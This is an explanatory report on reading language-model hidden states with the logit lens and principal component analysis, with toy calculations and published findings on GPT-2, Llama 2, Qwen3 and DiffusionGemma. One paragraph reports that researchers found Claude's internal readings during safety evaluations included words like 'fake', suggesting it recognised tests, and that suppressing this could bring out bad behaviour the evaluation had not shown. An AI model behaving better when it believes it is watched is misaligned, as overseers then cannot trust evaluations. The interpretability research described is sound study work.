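# Reading the middle layers of language models with the logit lens and principal component analysis

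## How a transformer turns text into vectors and back into words

A language model such as GPT-2, Llama or Claude takes in text, computes on long lists of numbers, and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. People can't read the intermediate numbers directly, and much of interpretability, the field that studies the inside of such models, consists of attempts to make sense of them. Two of the simplest tools are the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to these numbers partway through the computation, and principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the directions along which many of these lists differ most. Both tools depend on details of how the model works, which this section explains.

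### From a token to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In one version of Claude, for instance, the last two tokens of "crookedly" are "ook" and "edly". A model's vocabulary is the list of all tokens it can handle, usually tens of thousands or more.

A transformer first looks up a vector for each token of the input, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, called its coordinates. These vectors are rows of the embedding matrix, W_E, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Small models use vectors with hundreds of coordinates, while those in large models can have tens of thousands.

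The vector then passes through a stack of layers, from a dozen to a hundred or so. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network (or MLP) transforms what is now at this position. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update of the same length and adds it on:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Here h_l is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for one token position after l layers, h_0 is the embedding, and F_l is everything the next layer computes. F_l also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions, through attention. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this in unrolled form, with the hidden state at any depth equal to the embedding plus the sum of all updates so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*,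 named this running sum the residual stream and described it as a channel through which all layers communicate. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state (the final normalisation) and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which holds one vector per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1.

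A toy model with two layers, vectors of four coordinates and a vocabulary of three tokens shows all the steps. The numbers are invented. The text so far is "The capital of France is", and the vectors in W_U are (1, 0, 0, 1) for "Paris", (0, 1, 1, −1) for "London" and (0, 1, −1, 0) for "the".

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the last token, "is" | h_0 = (1, 0, 2, 1) |
| First layer adds (3, 1, 0, 0) | h_1 = (4, 1, 2, 1) |
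| Second layer adds (5, 2, 1, 0) | h_2 = (9, 3, 3, 1) |
| Final normalisation divides by 5 | (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2) |
| Unembedding gives the logits | Paris 2.0, London 1.0, the 0.0 |
| Softmax gives the probabilities | Paris 67%, London 24%, the 9% |

The logit lens applies the last three steps to h_1 instead of h_2. The arithmetic is possible because every hidden state in the table has four coordinates, the number that W_U takes, but that doesn't guarantee the result is meaningful.

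### What the final normalisation does

The division by 5 in the toy example is RMSNorm, one of two kinds of normalisation in common use. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, which is the square root of the average of its squared coordinates. For (9, 3, 3, 1), the squares add up to 100, their average is 25, and the square root is 5.

The older kind, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation. The mean of (9, 3, 3, 1) is 4, so subtracting it leaves (5, −1, −1, −3). Dividing by the standard deviation, 3, gives roughly (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1). Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, hypothesized that the subtraction was unnecessary and proposed RMSNorm, which omits it. They reported comparable performance with 7 to 64 percent less running time, depending on the model. Llama and other models adopted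 RMSNorm.

Both kinds of normalisation remove the length of the vector, so if every coordinate of h_2 were twice as large, the logits would be the same. Modern models also normalise the input to each attention and feed-forward block (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). They don't normalise the running sum itself, so its length can change a good deal with depth.

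After rescaling, the model multiplies each coordinate by a gain learned in training (LayerNorm usually adds a learned offset as well). The toy example set all gains to 1. Changing only the first coordinate's gain to 0.5 would cut the logit of "Paris" from 2.0 to 1.1, barely above that of "London". Applying the model's output step to a hidden state therefore means including these gains before multiplying by W_U.

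### Tied and untied embeddings

A model has one matrix for turning tokens into vectors and another for turning vectors into token scores. In a tied model, the second matrix is the first with its rows and columns swapped. In an untied model, the two are trained separately. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) recommended tying, based on results from recurrent networks. Tying saves a lot of space in small models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two matrices account for over 73 percent of all parameters in Pythia 70M, a small untied model.

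Whether a model ties its input and output embeddings now depends mostly on its size. GPT-2, Gemma and the Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters tie them, while Qwen3 models from 8 billion upwards, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 do not. Llama varies by version. Lopardo and colleagues list Llama 3 as untied, while *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) gives the later Llama-3.2 as an example of tying.

Elhage and colleagues warn against treating unembedding as the reverse of embedding, which would mean that applying W_U to a token's own embedding returns that token. In a model with no layers, the embedding goes straight to W_U, and the best the model can do is predict which token tends to follow the current one, so "Barack" should give "Obama" rather than "Barack".

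Measurements by Lopardo and colleagues are consistent with the warning. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In an untied OLMo model with about a billion parameters, the input and output vectors of the same token had an average similarity of 0.012, so they were practically unrelated before any transformation. The team then compared the shared matrix of a tied OLMo with each of the untied matrices. After fitting the best linear map between the matrices, they found a similarity of 0.719 with the output matrix and 0.525 with the input matrix. A tied embedding therefore seems to be mostly an output matrix that also has to serve as an input matrix. The two OLMo runs used different versions of the training data, which makes the comparison slightly less clear, but a second pair of models (GPT-Neo and Pythia) showed the same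 tendency.

### A few measures

Later sections need a small stock of geometry and statistics.

A direction is a vector of length 1, such as (0.6, 0.8) in the plane. The projection of a vector onto a direction measures how far the vector extends in that direction. To compute it, we multiply the matching coordinates and add the products, so the projection of (5, 10) onto (0.6, 0.8) is 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11. We compute a token's logit the same way from the normalised hidden state and the token's vector in W_U, except that the token's vector can have any length.

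Variance measures how much a quantity spreads around its mean. Suppose four hidden states have the values 2, 4, 4 and 6 in their first coordinate. The mean is 4, the squared differences from it are 4, 0, 0 and 4, and the variance is their average, 2. Covariance measures whether two quantities move together. If the second coordinate of the same four states is 1, 2, 2 and 3, it rises with the first. The covariance is the average product of the two coordinates' differences from their means, which is 1 here. If the second coordinate were 3, 2, 2 and 1, the covariance would be −1. PCA starts from a table of the variances and covariances of all the coordinates.

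A token's rank is its position when all tokens are sorted by logit from highest to lowest. In the toy example, "Paris" has rank 1 and "the" has rank 3. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a token at rank 500 is still in the top one percent, but a list of the top ten tokens would not include it.

Ranks ignore how the probability is spread across tokens, so researchers compare whole predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each token, they take the logarithm of its probability in the first prediction divided by its probability in the second. They then average these logarithms, weighting each by the token's probability in the first prediction. The result is 0 when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. If the toy model's output is 67, 24 and 9 percent and a reading from an earlier layer gives each token one third, the divergence of the output from that reading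 is about 0.38 bits (with logarithms to base 2). The order of the predictions matters, and swapping them here gives about 0.45 bits.

Real values can be much larger. Lopardo and colleagues compared the final output of the two OLMo models with what a trained variant of the logit lens could recover at the input layer, and found a divergence of about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 in the untied one. A divergence of 7 bits results, for example, when the final output gives a probability of 1 to a token that the earlier reading gave 1/128. The tied model had the larger divergence, even though one might expect sharing a matrix between input and output to bring the first layers closer to the output.

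### Why the coordinates have no labels

There is no reason to expect a single coordinate of a hidden state, say coordinate 412, to stand for something like past tense. Every part of the model that uses the residual stream does so through a matrix. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could therefore rotate the whole space, adjust all those matrices to match, and have a model with exactly the same behaviour but entirely different coordinates. The rotation would change the individual numbers in a hidden state but preserve its position relative to the vectors in W_U.

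In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream of a 200-million-parameter model. The model used a form of RMSNorm with a single gain, so that normalisation would not interfere with the rotation. Its prediction error changed very little, by less than it varies between training runs with different random starting points.

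However, large values are not spread evenly across the coordinates, as they would be if the coordinates were arbitrary. Earlier work by Tim Dettmers had found coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. In the 2023 experiments, a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280. The team ruled out normalisation as the cause and tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its corrections separately for each coordinate. Although no coordinate has an assigned meaning, a few, called rogue dimensions, can dominate any statistic that depends on size.

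Another reason to look for meaning in directions instead of single coordinates is that many pieces of information have to share the same coordinates. A feed-forward block typically has four times as many internal units (neurons) as the stream has coordinates. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain 100 times as many neurons as there are coordinates to carry their results.

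### Why read a hidden state before the model answers

A model's output doesn't show the intermediate steps of a computation, and sometimes it doesn't show the result either. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2. The model's output at that point was just the sentence. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a later refinement of the logit lens, to read the hidden states partway through the word "crookedly". The first readable layers gave words like "arithmetic" and "math", later layers gave "nine", and layers after those gave "seven". The last layers instead gave "edly", the next piece of the word being copied.

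Neither number was in the output, and reading only the final hidden state would have missed both. Over many trials, the target of such an instruction appeared in a substantial fraction of readings, and it almost never appeared without the instruction. These readings don't show whether the model used the nine to arrive at the seven. To find out, researchers need to change the hidden state during a run and observe how the output changes.

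These readings are of practical interest when the model's unstated processing concerns something more important than arithmetic. The same researchers found that in some safety evaluations the readings included words like "fake" and "fictional", which they took as signs that the model had identified the evaluation as a test. Suppressing those representations could bring out bad behaviour that the evaluation had not otherwise shown.

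The Claude experiment also shows how much a reading depends on depth. Because models differ in their number of layers, the experiment measured depth as a percentage, from 0 at the bottom of the stack to 100 at the top. Readings from roughly the first third were noisy and mostly uninterpretable, and those from the last few layers shifted to the next token. This report therefore calls roughly the first third of a model's layers early, the last few late, and those in between middle. In a 60-layer model, layers 1 to 20 are early and perhaps the last four or five are late, but these boundaries are approximate and vary from model to model.

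## How the logit lens turns a hidden state into words

The logit lens gives the prediction a model would make if it skipped its remaining layers. It needs no training or extra data, because the two operations it uses, the final normalisation and the multiplication by W_U, are already part of the model.

### Deriving the formula

Each layer adds its update to the residual stream, so the last hidden state equals any earlier one plus every update that comes after it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, use this to write the final logits of a model with L layers as

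logits = W_U norm(h_l + F_l + F_(l+1) + … + F_(L−1))

Here norm is the final normalisation, and each F is an update that one of the later layers computed in this run. The formula gives the same logits for every choice of l, because the sum in the brackets is always h_L. The logit lens sets all the later updates to zero, which leaves

LogitLens(h_l) = W_U norm(h_l)

At the last layer, no updates remain to be set to zero, so the lens returns the model's actual output. At earlier layers, the lens leaves out the effect of the remaining updates, so its result can differ a lot from the output. Training optimizes only the model's final output, so it does not require W_U to give sensible tokens for a hidden state from layer 10. Researchers have to check whether it does for each model, and Belrose and colleagues list several models on which the plain lens works poorly.

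### The procedure, with a small example

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, give the full procedure in formulas. In words, it has four steps:

1. Run the model once on a text and save the hidden state after every layer, at every position.
2. Choose a layer and a position, and apply the final normalisation to that hidden state, including the learned gains.
3. Multiply the result by W_U (and add the bias, if the model has one). This gives one logit per token in the vocabulary.
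4. Apply softmax to get probabilities, and sort the tokens. The top of the sorted list is the token readout.

One run of the model produces the hidden states for all layers and positions. Programmers usually save them with hooks, small functions that copy a layer's output during the run. Toolkits such as *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) automate the work for common models.

In a small example, the vocabulary has three tokens, with the vectors (2, 0, 0) for "Berlin", (0, 2, 0) for "Paris" and (1, 1, 0) for "city". The model uses RMSNorm without gains. The text is "The capital of Germany is", and the hidden state of "is" after a middle layer is (3, 1, 0).

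The squared coordinates are 9, 1 and 0. Their average is 3.33, and its square root is 1.83. Dividing the coordinates by 1.83 gives (1.64, 0.55, 0). The logits are then 3.29 for "Berlin", 1.10 for "Paris" and 2.19 for "city", and softmax turns them into probabilities of about 69, 8 and 23 percent. So if the model stopped here, its most likely answer would be "Berlin".

The "city" vector lies halfway between the other two, so its logit is always the average of theirs, and "city" can never rank first on its own. Even if a layer had narrowed the answer only to "some European capital", with a hidden state of (1, 1, 0), each token would get a probability of one third. The readout depends on the relative positions of the token vectors as well as on the hidden state.

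Not every published formula includes the normalisation. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the hidden state by W_U directly. (The paper applies the lens to a speech model and finds that its middle layers anticipate the user's next words while it listens.) In the toy example, leaving out the normalisation would make the logits 6, 2 and 4 and raise "Berlin" from 69 to 87 percent. The order stays the same because RMSNorm without gains divides every entry of the hidden state by the same number, but leaving out a normalisation with gains could change it. Without normalisation, the probabilities also become more extreme as hidden states grow longer, which makes layers harder to compare.

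Another practical problem is that one word often corresponds to several tokens. "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are different entries in the vocabulary, and a model may spread its probability over them. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes summing the probabilities of such variants, and adding Chinese equivalents for Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Longer names may have no token of their own. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for each name by the first tokens of its main words, took the best rank among them, and counted a hit if it was in the top 100. The logit lens rarely found the unstated names by that measure, in layers where the Jacobian lens often did.

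### Three ways to display the readings

A text of ten tokens in a 48-layer model gives 480 readings, each with a score for every token in the vocabulary. That is too much to read through, so the usual display is a grid with layers on one axis and positions on the other. *PatchLens* (2026) describes each cell as containing the most probable token and one number, represented by the cell's colour.

Researchers commonly show one of three things at each layer. The first is the top token with its logit or probability. The second is the rank of the token that the model puts first in its final output, which may be the wrong answer. The third is the KL divergence of the final output distribution from the lens's distribution at that layer.

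Suppose that the toy model's hidden state is (1, 2, 0) after an early layer, (3, 1, 0) after a middle one and (6, 0, 0) at the end. The three displays would then look like this:

| Hidden state | Top token | Rank of "Berlin" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | Paris, 60% | 3 | 2.0 bits |
| (3, 1, 0) | Berlin, 69% | 1 | 0.08 bits |
| (6, 0, 0) | Berlin, 83% | 1 | 0 |

In a vocabulary of three tokens, the final answer's rank adds little to knowing the top token, but in a vocabulary of 50,000 it can show the answer climbing from rank 20,000 to rank 12 while another token is still on top. The KL divergence can keep changing after the rank reaches 1, because the model may still be adjusting its confidence.

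Researchers can also rank just a few chosen tokens. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal ranked the answer letters for 100 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Just before layer 25, the letter with the highest logit was correct for 26 percent of questions, close to chance. At layer 25 it was correct for 87 percent, and the model's final accuracy was 86 percent.

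They conclude that the model commits to its answer at this layer. The jump would look the same, though, if the model had reached its answer in an earlier layer and only here converted it into a form that W_U can turn into a letter. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had a smaller jump, from 24 to 63 percent at layer 18, and then improved to 80 percent over the remaining layers.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

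The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*. A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an earlier transformer, had described essentially the same technique a few months before. Nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, hidden states with 1,600 coordinates and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Nostalgebraist rescaled the hidden states but left out the learned part of the normalisation, so the readings differ slightly from those the formula above gives.

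The main text was a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The readouts tended to go through three phases. In the first layers they were often nonsense, such as "Garland". Then came shallow guesses, which had the right part of speech or style but little else. The guesses then improved, gradually approaching the final output. Some positions skipped one or more of these phases.

The wrong guesses were often reasonable. After "GPT-3, an", intermediate layers gave "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", the first piece of "autoregressive", they gave "oreceptor" before changing to "oregressive". After "model with 175", they gave "million", and the model finally predicted a comma, although the correct word was "billion". By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually near the top of the list, even if it was not yet first.

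Nostalgebraist was more surprised by how fast the input disappeared. Because GPT-2 is a tied model, applying the lens to a token's embedding gives back something close to that token. After a single layer, the input token was no longer at the top of the readout, though one might expect it to fade slowly over the first half of the model while the prediction emerges in the second half. Measured by KL divergence, the reading after the first layer was already more like the final output than like the input, and later readings approached the output smoothly. Nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 converts its input into a prediction almost at once and refines it in the remaining layers.

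To see how GPT-2 can repeat a rare word from earlier in the text, nostalgebraist gave it a sentence about people who say "plasma" and mean a state of matter, followed by a second sentence that began "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but the word ranked poorly and did not appear in the readout until the very last layers. Barez and colleagues say the same pattern can occur when a model has to continue a repetition in complicated text. The distribution stays flat through the early and middle layers and settles on one token only near the end.

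So information about "plasma" must have been somewhere in the hidden states throughout. A correction prompted by two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, partly explains where. KL divergence is not a distance, and two distributions that are both close to a third can be far from each other. A large drop in divergence from the output therefore doesn't imply an equally large move away from the input.

Nostalgebraist then compared each layer with the input and still found a jump after the first layer, but a far smaller one. The input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands rather than the tens of thousands. This was too low to appear in a short list of top tokens, but still above most other tokens. The first "plasma" in the text survived especially well, which would allow a later position to copy it.

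Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens. The same data contain evidence against this, since "G" and "PT" were not well preserved in the passage from the GPT-3 paper, even though "GPT" appeared there for the first time. The claim that the model discards its input was also too strong, and it doesn't hold for all models. Belrose and colleagues found that in two later open models, BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens often gives the input token as its top prediction in more than half of the layers.

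### Why the readings make sense at all

The lens can give nothing useful even for a model that behaves exactly like GPT-2. In nostalgebraist's example, each layer first rotates the hidden state in some arbitrary way. The rotations lose no information, and later layers can account for them, but W_U is suited only to how the last layer arranges the hidden state.

In the toy example, a quarter turn in the plane of the first two coordinates changes (3, 1, 0) to (−1, 3, 0). The lens would now give "Paris" 89 percent and "Berlin" 1 percent. If a later layer turned the vector back, the model would still answer "Berlin", and the reading in between would simply be wrong. (In the single rotation that Elhage and colleagues considered, W_U rotates too, so the readings stay the same.)

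Nostalgebraist gives two reasons why training doesn't produce such a model. The first is the residual connections. Each layer adds its update to the hidden state, so a layer whose update is zero leaves the hidden state unchanged. To carry out the quarter turn, a layer would have to add (−4, 2, 0), which is longer than the hidden state itself. Layers therefore tend to keep using the same directions for the same things unless there is a reason to change them.

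The second reason is weight decay, a common part of training that penalises large weights. The penalty grows with the square of each weight. If one layer makes a change using a weight of 4, the penalty is 16. If four layers each make a quarter of that change using a weight of 1, the total penalty is only 4. Training therefore favours many small steps in the same direction over one big step, which would explain why the readings usually change gradually.

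This explanation is plausible, but nostalgebraist did not test it, which could be done by training models with and without weight decay. He also noted that it doesn't explain the jump after the first layer. A commenter suggested that this jump occurs because the embedding contains information about only one token, and the first layer adds information from the rest of the text.

### "The capital of Germany is" in Llama 2

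Three years later, *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* (2023) applied the lens to Llama-2-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. The post followed the hidden state of the last token of "The capital of Germany is" through all 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

After the first layer, the top token is "nt", a common continuation of "is" (as in "isn't") that is unrelated to Germany. This is the kind of prediction to expect from a model that has hardly used the context yet.

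By layer 11, the readout contains "Metropol" and "град", non-English words for a city. By layer 14, English words related to the question appear. At layer 19, the readout includes "Capital", "Germany" and "Berlin". The probability of "Berlin" is still below 1 percent there, but it rises to 96 percent over layers 20 to 24.

After layer 24, the probability of "Berlin" falls again and other continuations become more likely, including "a", "the", "home" and "located", as in "The capital of Germany is located in". The model's task is to predict text, and a sentence that starts like this often continues with something other than the city's name. The researcher called the computation in these last layers mostly redundant because the model had already found the answer, which is fair if one only wants to know the capital.

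The order of the readings suggests that the model first identifies the kind of answer, then the topic, and then the answer itself. A single prompt can't show how general this order is. The lens also doesn't show whether the model used the earlier words to get to "Berlin", so the researcher then changed the computation at layer 14 and observed the effect on the output.

### Reading a single attention or feed-forward block

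The readings so far show what the residual stream contains after a whole layer. Often one wants to know which part of the layer was responsible for a change. If a_l is the output of the attention block and m_l that of the feed-forward block, then

h_(l+1) = h_l + a_l + m_l

The safest way to see a block's effect is to apply the lens to the residual stream before and after it. *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) does this for GPT-2 with the text "The capital of Japan is the city of". The probability of "Tokyo" rises from less than 1 percent before the attention block in layer 14 to 25 percent after it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) applies the lens before each of the two blocks in every layer to find where models lose the correct answer when counting letters.

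The same formula works on a_l or m_l alone, because both have as many coordinates as the hidden state. In Llama 2, applying the lens to the output of the attention block in layer 24 consistently gave tokens related to countries, even when the text had little to do with them. A sentence about the most important political question in the world gave Ukraine, Russia, China and Israel, among others, and a sentence about pineapples gave Hawaii. Most of this never reached the model's output. When the model continued the sentence about pineapples, it wrote about desserts and drinks.

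The logit lens can also be applied to the individual heads of an attention block. A head is one of several smaller attention computations that run in parallel, and a matrix called W_O maps their results into the residual stream. In the Tokyo example, the two largest heads gave "Yamato" (an old name for Japan) and "cities", and Katz and Belinkov suggest that these combine into "Tokyo".

Reading an attention head's output with the logit lens requires multiplying it by W_O first. Katz and Belinkov tested this on GPT-2 medium with 100 factual prompts. They compared the top 50 tokens for each head with the top 50 for the outputs of the attention block, the layer and the whole model. Without W_O, they found no relation between the heads' tokens and the others. With W_O, the lists overlapped, and the overlap grew with depth until it dropped somewhat in the last layers. The logit lens can therefore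 produce a list of tokens for a vector even if W_U isn't meant for that kind of vector.

Another drawback of reading a block alone is that the normalisation removes the size of the vector. The model adds (3, −1, 0) between the last two rows of the toy table. The lens gives "Berlin" 89 percent for this update, but it would give the same for (0.03, −0.01, 0), which would hardly change the output. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses readings of single blocks to detect false answers, and accordingly treats them as the preferences of one block, not as predictions of the next token.

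An example from Katz and Belinkov shows that treating the top token of a block's output as a prediction can be misleading. They gave GPT-2 small a text in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". In layer 10, the logit lens reads the attention block's output as "John" and gives "Mary" only about 2 percent. After the model adds this output to the residual stream, the lens gives "Mary" almost 93 percent there. Anyone who looked only at the block's top token would conclude that the block was making the wrong name more likely.

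Direct logit attribution is more suitable for measuring how much a block contributed to a particular logit. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it relies on the final logits being a linear function of the sum of all updates. This holds only when the divisor in the normalisation is fixed, so we divide every part by the root mean square of the final hidden state, which is 3.46 for (6, 0, 0). The logit of "Berlin" is then 12 / 3.46, or 3.46. The earlier state (3, 1, 0) and the update (3, −1, 0) contribute 1.73 each. For "Paris", they contribute 0.58 and −0.58, which cancel out. Unlike separate lens readings, these contributions add up exactly to the final logits, and an update a hundred times smaller would contribute a hundred times less.

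### A recent use on a text diffusion model

Researchers have since extended the lens to vectors that GPT-2 and Llama 2 don't have. DiffusionGemma, a language model from Google, fills in a whole stretch of text at once instead of writing one token after another, then revises it over many rounds called denoising steps. It passes vectors rather than finished tokens from one step to the next, so more of its computation takes place in a form that people can't read.

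Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, applied the logit lens to these vectors, then replaced each vector with only its top tokens, discarding the rest. The model kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks, so the part of the vectors that the lens can read was enough for most of what the model did on these tasks. This is stronger evidence that the readout is informative than a list of plausible words would be. Most of the top tokens were also identical or similar in meaning to nearby tokens in the finished text, but in the first few stretches of text, about 10 percent were neither.

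This result affects how much of the model's work counts as hidden. The longest chain of computation between two readable points is only 1.1 times as long as in the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if the vectors count as readable, but 28.6 times as long if they don't. Engels and colleagues add that someone can read each step without understanding how the model gets from one to the next. When they asked DiffusionGemma to count the perfect squares between 400 and 800 and to give the number before the list, it guessed wrong, wrote the list, and then went back and corrected the number.

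## How principal component analysis finds the main directions in hidden states

PCA compares many hidden states, while the logit lens reads one at a time. It doesn't use W_U or labels, so it produces vectors and numbers rather than words. PCA is much older than language models, and some of the clearest warnings about it come from neuroscience, where researchers apply it to recordings of many neurons.

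### The algorithm

1. Run the model on a set of texts and save one hidden state per text, always from the same layer and the same kind of position, such as the last token. With n texts and d coordinates, this gives a table X with n rows and d columns.
2. Subtract from each column its mean. This step is called centring.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation that writes the table as X = U S Vᵀ. The rows of Vᵀ are the principal components, and S holds one singular value for each, from largest to smallest.
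4. Keep the first few components. The variance along component i is its squared singular value divided by n, and its share of the total variance is its explained variance.

EPFL's course page *Principal component analysis* defines the first component as the direction of length 1 along which the projected data have the largest variance. Each later component is the direction with the largest variance among all those perpendicular to the earlier components. A hidden state's score on a component is its projection onto that component.

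A small example has four hidden states: (3, 1, 30), (3, 1, −30), (1, 3, 30) and (1, 3, −30). The first two come from prompts whose answer is "Berlin" and the other two from prompts whose answer is "Paris". The third coordinate is 30 if the prompt is a question and −30 if it is an unfinished statement.

The mean is (2, 2, 0), so centring gives (1, −1, 30), (1, −1, −30), (−1, 1, 30) and (−1, 1, −30). The third coordinate has a variance of 900. The first two have a variance of 1 each and a covariance of −1. PCA therefore finds these components:

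| Component | Variance | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 900 | 99.8% |
| (0.71, −0.71, 0) | 2 | 0.2% |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0 | 0% |

The first component separates questions from statements, and the second separates Berlin from Paris. Keeping only the first would lose the contrast between the cities. In the toy vocabulary of the previous section, the vectors for "Berlin" and "Paris" have a 0 in the third coordinate, so only the second component affects which city ranks higher. Explained variance measures how much a sample of hidden states spreads in a direction, which can be very different from how much that direction affects the output.

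The percentages are also unreliable when the sample is small. Johnstone and Paul (2018) point out in *PCA in High Dimensions* that the measured variances of components are biased upwards when the number of coordinates is comparable to the number of samples. For example, if 1,000 hidden states with 1,000 coordinates were pure noise with a true variance of 1 in every direction, the first component would have a measured variance of about 4. A simple check is to run PCA on each half of the data and see whether the same directions come out, though this makes each sample even smaller.

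### The sign of a component is arbitrary

Reversing a direction doesn't change the variance along it, because the variance depends on squared scores. In the example, (0.71, −0.71, 0) gives the Berlin prompts a score of 1.41 and the Paris prompts −1.41. The direction (−0.71, 0.71, 0) swaps the two scores and is an equally good second component. Which one a program returns depends on the software.

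The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so if true statements score high on the first component at layer 14 and low at layer 15, the model may have changed nothing between the layers. Researchers can fix the sign with a few labelled examples, or reverse a component whenever it points away from the matching one in the previous layer. When two components have equal variance, their directions are also arbitrary, because any two perpendicular directions in the same plane capture the same variance.

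### Three kinds of input

PCA finds the directions along which its input vectors vary most, so the choice of vectors usually matters more than any detail of the algorithm. Raw hidden states need the least preparation, but they reflect every difference between the texts, including topic, length and format.

Subtracting the hidden states of paired prompts can remove some of the effect of format. If two prompts differ only in the city, the part due to their shared format cancels. In the example, (3, 1, 30) − (1, 3, 30) is (2, −2, 0), and the pair of statements gives the same result.

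Centring then removes the contrast we want. Each difference is a shift common to all pairs plus a deviation specific to that pair. Subtracting the mean removes the common shift, so PCA finds only the directions in which the deviations vary. Here both differences are (2, −2, 0), so centring turns them into (0, 0, 0) and PCA finds no direction. Averaging the differences would have kept the contrast, giving (2, −2, 0).

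Badly matched pairs make this worse. Pairing each question with a statement gives the differences (2, −2, 60) and (2, −2, −60). Centring leaves only (0, 0, 60) and (0, 0, −60), so the first principal component is the format direction, with 100 percent of the variance. Averaging the original differences still gives (2, −2, 0).

One remedy is to reverse the subtraction in every other pair, so that the common shift points one way in half of the differences and the opposite way in the rest. Another is to skip the centring. Both work only if the two hidden states in each pair are otherwise well matched. If they are drawn at random, the covariance of their difference is twice that of the raw states, so PCA finds the same components as it would without pairing.

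The third input is one average per concept. Averaging the two Berlin states gives (3, 1, 0), and averaging the two Paris states gives (1, 3, 0). This cancels the effect of the format without pairing any states.

| Input | Vectors after centring | First component |
|---|---|---|
| Raw hidden states | (1, −1, ±30), (−1, 1, ±30) | Format, 99.8% |
| Matched differences, same order | (0, 0, 0) twice | None |
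| Matched differences, alternating order | (2, −2, 0), (−2, 2, 0) | City, 100% |
| Averages per city | (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) | City, 100% |

The last 100 percent means little, because two averages always lie on a line. Twelve averages can have at most eleven components, however scattered the individual hidden states are. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) uses averages like these for ordered values and counts the components needed to explain 90 percent of the variance between them. It cautions that even if the averages lie almost on a line, the hidden states of individual tokens may not.

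### True and false statements in Llama 2

The best-known use of PCA on raw hidden states is a test of whether models represent truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Each dataset followed a fixed template, so its statements differed in little besides their truth.

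Marks and Tegmark first had to decide which hidden states to use. They gave the model a prompt ending in "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding one from a prompt that had "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Replacing hidden states in three groups moved the answer towards "TRUE". These groups were at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including the full stop), and at the end of the prompt, where the model's output step already gave words like "true". They chose the second group, which comes after the whole statement but before the answer. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they used the hidden state at the full stop in layer 15 of 40.

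Marks and Tegmark then removed the question about truth and ran PCA on the statements alone. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements separated clearly in the first two components. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this separation was absent from the early layers and appeared rapidly in what they call the early-middle layers, though somewhat later for statements that join two claims with "and".

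Separating true from false statements in one dataset doesn't establish that the direction represents truth. The direction can differ for negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France". In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the original and negated statements separated along the same line but in opposite directions. At layer 12, the two directions were roughly perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned.

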